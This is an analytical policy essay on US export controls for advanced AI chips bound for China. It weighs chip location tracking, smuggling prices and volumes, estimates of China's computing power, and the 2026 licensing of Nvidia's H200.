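The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so it would not necessarily lead to timed replies. According to Rehman's blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the March version counted periodic audits at the buyer's site as one acceptable mechanism. Rehman claims no legal expertise but makes the good point that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, and that buyers who know when auditors are coming can prepare.

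That version also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. If smuggling continued at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, about 480,000 H100-equivalents would reach China in that year, although the new license requirements should reduce that number. Tracking also would not recover chips already in China.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. But Nvidia's own software makes it hard to argue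 that estimating a chip's country is infeasible, though doing so for every exported chip, including those whose owners don't want to be found, is harder.

Cost is a reasonable objection to timed replies, but probably not a decisive one. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, concludes that they would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They would be cheaper than relying on physical inspections, particularly as the number of chips grows, because one server can check thousands of chips while an inspector has to travel to each building. CSET supports using both, with inspectors following up on suspicious replies. It also warns that tracking has serious shortcomings that policymakers have paid too little attention to, and suggests letting companies try different methods before BIS chooses one.

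The privacy concern depends on what the system collects. Fleet Intelligence shows Nvidia how hard a customer's chips are working, which could reveal something about the customer's business. A location check needs only the chip's identity and the time of the reply. Even so, a list of where all the advanced chips are would be valuable to spies and thieves. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, partly to avoid conflicts of interest. Otherwise Nvidia would be checking its own customers, and it could lose a large buyer by reporting a missing chip.

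Nvidia has spoken most strongly about the risk of tampering. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). This is a good argument against a switch that lets someone disable a chip remotely, but a weaker one against a location check, which only needs the chip to sign a number. Any code that handles messages from the internet can have flaws, but data-center servers already run a great deal of such code. Without a kill switch, a chip that Nvidia locates in Shenzhen will keep working, but the discovery can lead investigators to the original buyer, and Nvidia can refuse to sell to that buyer again.

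Buyers may also distrust an American chip that reports its position. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible backdoors, according to a Vietnam Star article. A data center in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia could also prefer a Chinese chip without American monitoring. But an analyst quoted in the same article argues that companies could use the records to prove to regulators that their chips are where they should be. That proof could be very useful to an honest operator in one of the five countries that now need licenses. Nvidia's decision to require foreign neoclouds to use the software also suggests that it doesn't expect to lose many of them over it. However, customers who can't get comparable chips elsewhere may accept the monitoring without trusting it.

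## How much leakage can a control survive?

Even with location checks and more inspectors, some restricted goods will reach barred buyers. Judging whether this defeats a control requires knowing how much the buyer needs and how much it can get in other ways, as well as how much is smuggled. Critics often treat each new smuggling case as proof that the controls have failed. Grunewald and Fist conclude that AI chip smuggling has probably reached a scale that "significantly undermines" American policy. They may be right, but the number of smuggled chips alone isn't enough to establish it.

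### One drawing or a million chips

Suppose a control stops 95 percent of attempts to evade it. If a government wants a centrifuge design and its agents make 50 separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent.

If 5 percent of smuggling attempts succeed, a government that wants a design needs only one success, because its engineers can copy the drawing as often as they like. If the same government tries to bring in a million AI chips through many small shipments, it gets about 50,000. The control has failed to protect the design but has kept out most of the chips.

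A machine tool is more like the design. A factory may need only a few, and each can shape parts for a decade or more, so one diverted shipment can matter for years. But the machines need spare parts and repairs, which the maker can refuse to supply.

Weapons makers need few common microchips compared with what the world produces. If a missile factory needs 100,000 navigation chips a year and the world makes 100 million of that type, a leak of 0.1 percent is enough to supply it. Export controls can make such chips more expensive, but they will rarely cause a lasting shortage.

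AI chips are different because a country that wants to compete in AI needs a large share of world output. Even so, a small leak from a very large producer can matter to the buyer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 880,000. If 1 percent of Nvidia's output leaked to China, China would gain 230,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of Huawei's production.

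A few AI chips are also enough for some purposes. A military laboratory can run a trained model on one server, and no limit on volume will stop every laboratory from getting one. *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favors strict controls, argues that even small licensed sales would help the Chinese military because the American chips are better than Chinese ones.

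### What a smuggled server costs

The main argument for a leaky control is that it still makes the goods more expensive and less reliable. If AI servers could pass freely through Malaysia, they would cost about the same in Shenzhen as in Texas. The price gap is therefore a rough measure of how hard it is to get another server through. Strong Chinese demand can't explain a lasting gap by itself, because if smuggling were easy, traders would bring in more servers until the gap closed.

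In late 2025 the gap between Chinese and American prices was fairly small for servers with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. They sold in China for about 4 million yuan, or roughly $570,000, according to The Next Web (2026), which cites Reuters and gives the American price as about $550,000. By April 2026 the Chinese price was 7 million yuan, or $1 million. In July the Financial Times found prices above 8 million yuan, but it gave the American price as about $400,000, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*. The markup rose from about 4 percent to 100 percent if the American price was $550,000, or from about 43 percent to 175 percent if it was $400,000.

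The B300 was restricted throughout this period, but enforcement tightened, including the arrest of Super Micro's co-founder in March. Demand was also growing. This suggests that the rules alone did little to hinder smugglers until arrests began.

Older chips became more expensive too. Servers with the A100, which is more than five years old, roughly tripled in price to as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000), according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Some Chinese companies were also modifying gaming cards to run AI programs. Buyers who could easily get new chips would have little reason to pay these prices or modify gaming cards.

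A buyer with $100 million can get 100 servers at $1 million each, instead of 181 at $550,000. Delay also reduces what the buyer gets. IFP, another Washington think tank, says that chips are used to train leading models for roughly four years, so a six-month delay uses up an eighth of that time.

Nvidia would also not service a large cluster of smuggled chips, according to ChinaTalk, though it is unclear how well other engineers could repair one. Many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their books because they fear American sanctions, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. This makes it harder for them to plan a data center around smuggled chips.

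### Buyers who can afford the markup

One counterargument is that a government, or a company with government backing, can pay the higher prices that smugglers charge. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would have cost about $14 billion at the manufacturer's price of $18,000 to $25,000 each. If smugglers charged 1.5 to 2 times as much, Chinese buyers paid an extra $7 billion to $14 billion over two years. ByteDance alone was planning to spend about $14.3 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. Russia has also kept buying Chinese machine tools at several times what other customers pay.

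The markup also finances the smuggling. If a trader buys a B300 server for $550,000 and sells it for $1 million, the people along the route share $450,000, less their costs. Some of it stays with traders and freight companies in the hub, who have a reason to resist enforcement as a result. The share of servers a smuggler can lose and still break even has risen to almost two-thirds at the Financial Times's July prices.

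This reply is strongest for goods that a buyer needs in small numbers, since a government that wants a bomb won't abandon the project because one machine costs twice as much. It is weaker for AI chips. Chinese companies had plenty of money in 2026, and prices rose steeply because smugglers could not deliver as many servers as the companies wanted. Higher prices should attract more smugglers in time, but each new smuggler has to find a plausible buyer and a willing supplier.

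### How much of China's computing power was smuggled?

ChinaTalk's count, published in 2026, divides the AI computing power available to Chinese companies into four sources. The table gives its estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges.

| Source | Median | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
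| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |

ChinaTalk's median estimates imply that smuggled chips provide a quarter of the computing power inside China, excluding rented chips. Replacing only the smuggling estimate with Epoch AI's range gives a share of 18 to 54 percent, with a median of 33 percent. Including rented chips lowers the range to 11 to 40 percent.

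So the evidence doesn't yet show whether smuggling is a useful supplement or China's largest source of AI chips. The estimates for 2024 alone are even vaguer. According to CNAS (2025), which published Grunewald and Fist's paper, smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a median estimate of 10 percent. That range is too wide to show that smuggling significantly undermined the controls.

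Rented chips are probably a larger source than smuggled ones, and Southeast Asian data centers supply the largest share of them. Smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of ChinaTalk's total, so the smuggling figures alone understate other countries' role in China's supply. But ChinaTalk calls the rental estimate the most uncertain of its four, and that estimate includes data centers in the United States and Europe.

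The chips made by Chinese companies also depend on foreign parts. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents in that row, and its most capable chip of 2025 used TSMC's dies and South Korean memory. Huawei is now mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. It estimates that about 430,000 will use stockpiled memory or memory smuggled in 2025, 80,000 will use newly smuggled memory, 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the other 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory.

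A smuggled batch of memory can therefore be as valuable as a batch of finished AI chips, and is presumably easier to hide. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it also smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding the median smuggling estimate of 660,000 raises that to roughly 8 percent. Smuggling may have increased China's holdings by more than half, but it still left China far behind the United States.

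### The January 2026 rule

Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would deny licenses to send advanced AI chips to China. On 15 January, it began to consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's more powerful B200 does not.

The exporter has to show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample of the chips in the United States before export. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to first enter the United States, where they face a 25 percent tariff, according to Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

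Only exports from the United States qualify. BIS still presumes that it will deny a license to re-export the same chips to China from Malaysia, or to sell them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. On paper, Alibaba now has a better chance of getting H200s in Hangzhou than in Singapore. This favors the route that American officials can check, although they have far less control over the chips once they are in China.

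Weeks before the change, the Justice Department announced the Hao Global smuggling case, which involved H100s and H200s. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, called the new policy a strategic mistake. A defender of the rule replied that BIS would approve no chips for military end users. Kessler argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

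The H200 was an older design by then but still useful. IFP reports that, as of December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI chip clusters mainly used chips from the H200's generation, Hopper.

### Approved chips and delivered chips

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published data on AI chip licenses. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved about 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips.

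An H200 counts as about one H100, so the approved chips would equal at least 879,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than the median estimate of all chips smuggled into China through 2025, and about as much as Huawei's expected output for 2026. Companies asked for 3.4 million, which suggests that smuggling has left much of the demand unmet.

But few of the approved chips seem to have reached Chinese customers. Reuters reported in May that none had, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). In July Kessler told the committee that there had been "very few shipments". The committee's data also list several large orders as "not shipped" (Mathur, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, 2026).

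Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. At the planned price of about $27,000 per H200, that would buy about 89,000 chips, a tenth of the number approved. The actual number of H200s may be lower because the sales included other Hopper products.

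Beijing has also delayed the chips. About 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies have each received about 10,000. China wants its companies to rely less on American technology, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Beijing has told these companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. American rules require the licensed H200s to stay in China, so a company can't easily satisfy both governments.

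The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of them, or the sources may be wrong.

### What direct sales do to the smuggling trade

When a Chinese company can buy a chip legally, it has less reason to pay a smuggler. In December 2025, Reuters' sources expected a module of eight licensed H200s to cost about 1.5 million yuan, roughly 15 percent less than on the gray market, according to ServerNews. In an earlier example from Epoch AI, the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip in April 2025, and the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips were smuggled into China over the next three months. Gray-market demand appeared to fall when the ban ended in July.

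Most of the licensed H200s didn't arrive, so gray-market prices rose. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. CNA's sources also say small quantities of chips have gone through intermediaries and indirect routes. Some traders may therefore be helping customers get around Chinese import limits as well as American export controls.

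By a rough calculation, the smuggled share of new supply depends heavily on how many licensed chips are delivered. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. If they bring in the same number in 2026, Huawei makes 880,000 and licensed deliveries come to 89,000, smuggled chips would be 33 percent of the new supply, leaving out rentals and smaller Chinese chipmakers. If all 879,000 approved chips arrived, the smuggled share would be 21 percent. If legal sales also cut smuggling in half, it would be 12 percent.

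The control would then leak less, but China would have about 550,000 more H100-equivalents than in the first case. A falling smuggled share is therefore a poor sign of success if it falls because the government licenses the same chips. Smugglers would still use hubs to get chips above the January limits, such as the B200, and to supply buyers that BIS would refuse. Licensed chips could also reach a military laboratory from a data center in Shanghai without passing through a hub.

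### Is tighter control of the hubs worth the cost?

Supporters can point to the gap between American and Chinese chips. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027, in significant part because of export controls. If smuggled chips are a third of the computing power in China, closing the routes through a few countries would widen the gap further. The price increases of 2026 suggest that enforcement can do this, and CIMB's worst case for Malaysia, a loss of about $1 billion in 2027, is small compared with the value of the chips involved.

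Opponents argue that controls push buyers toward Chinese suppliers. ABC News' *Nvidia's CEO says it has US approval* reports that technology executives have warned that other countries could also turn to China's AI technology. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reports that some of China's largest technology companies are rushing to buy Huawei chips. But the Congressional Research Service notes that China was already pursuing self-reliance, and Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports this. Huawei also can't make many more chips until it gets more memory, so extra demand won't raise its output much in the next year or two, though the revenue may help it later.

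The damage to alliances is harder to estimate. A government that feels unfairly treated can hold up American inspections. Washington's licensing decisions make this problem worse, because Malaysian officials could reasonably ask why they should delay their own data centers and search cargo for AI chips while Washington approves hundreds of thousands of them for Tencent and Alibaba.

That objection is strong for the H200 and weak for newer chips, which the United States does not license for China and which Huawei can't match. Requiring licenses in the hubs is easiest to justify for those newer chips. For centrifuge parts and machine tools, requiring licenses for all of a hub's trade would burden many lawful buyers to stop a handful of shipments. Specific intelligence, like the tip that led inspectors to the BBC China, is likely to work better there, with less burden on lawful buyers.
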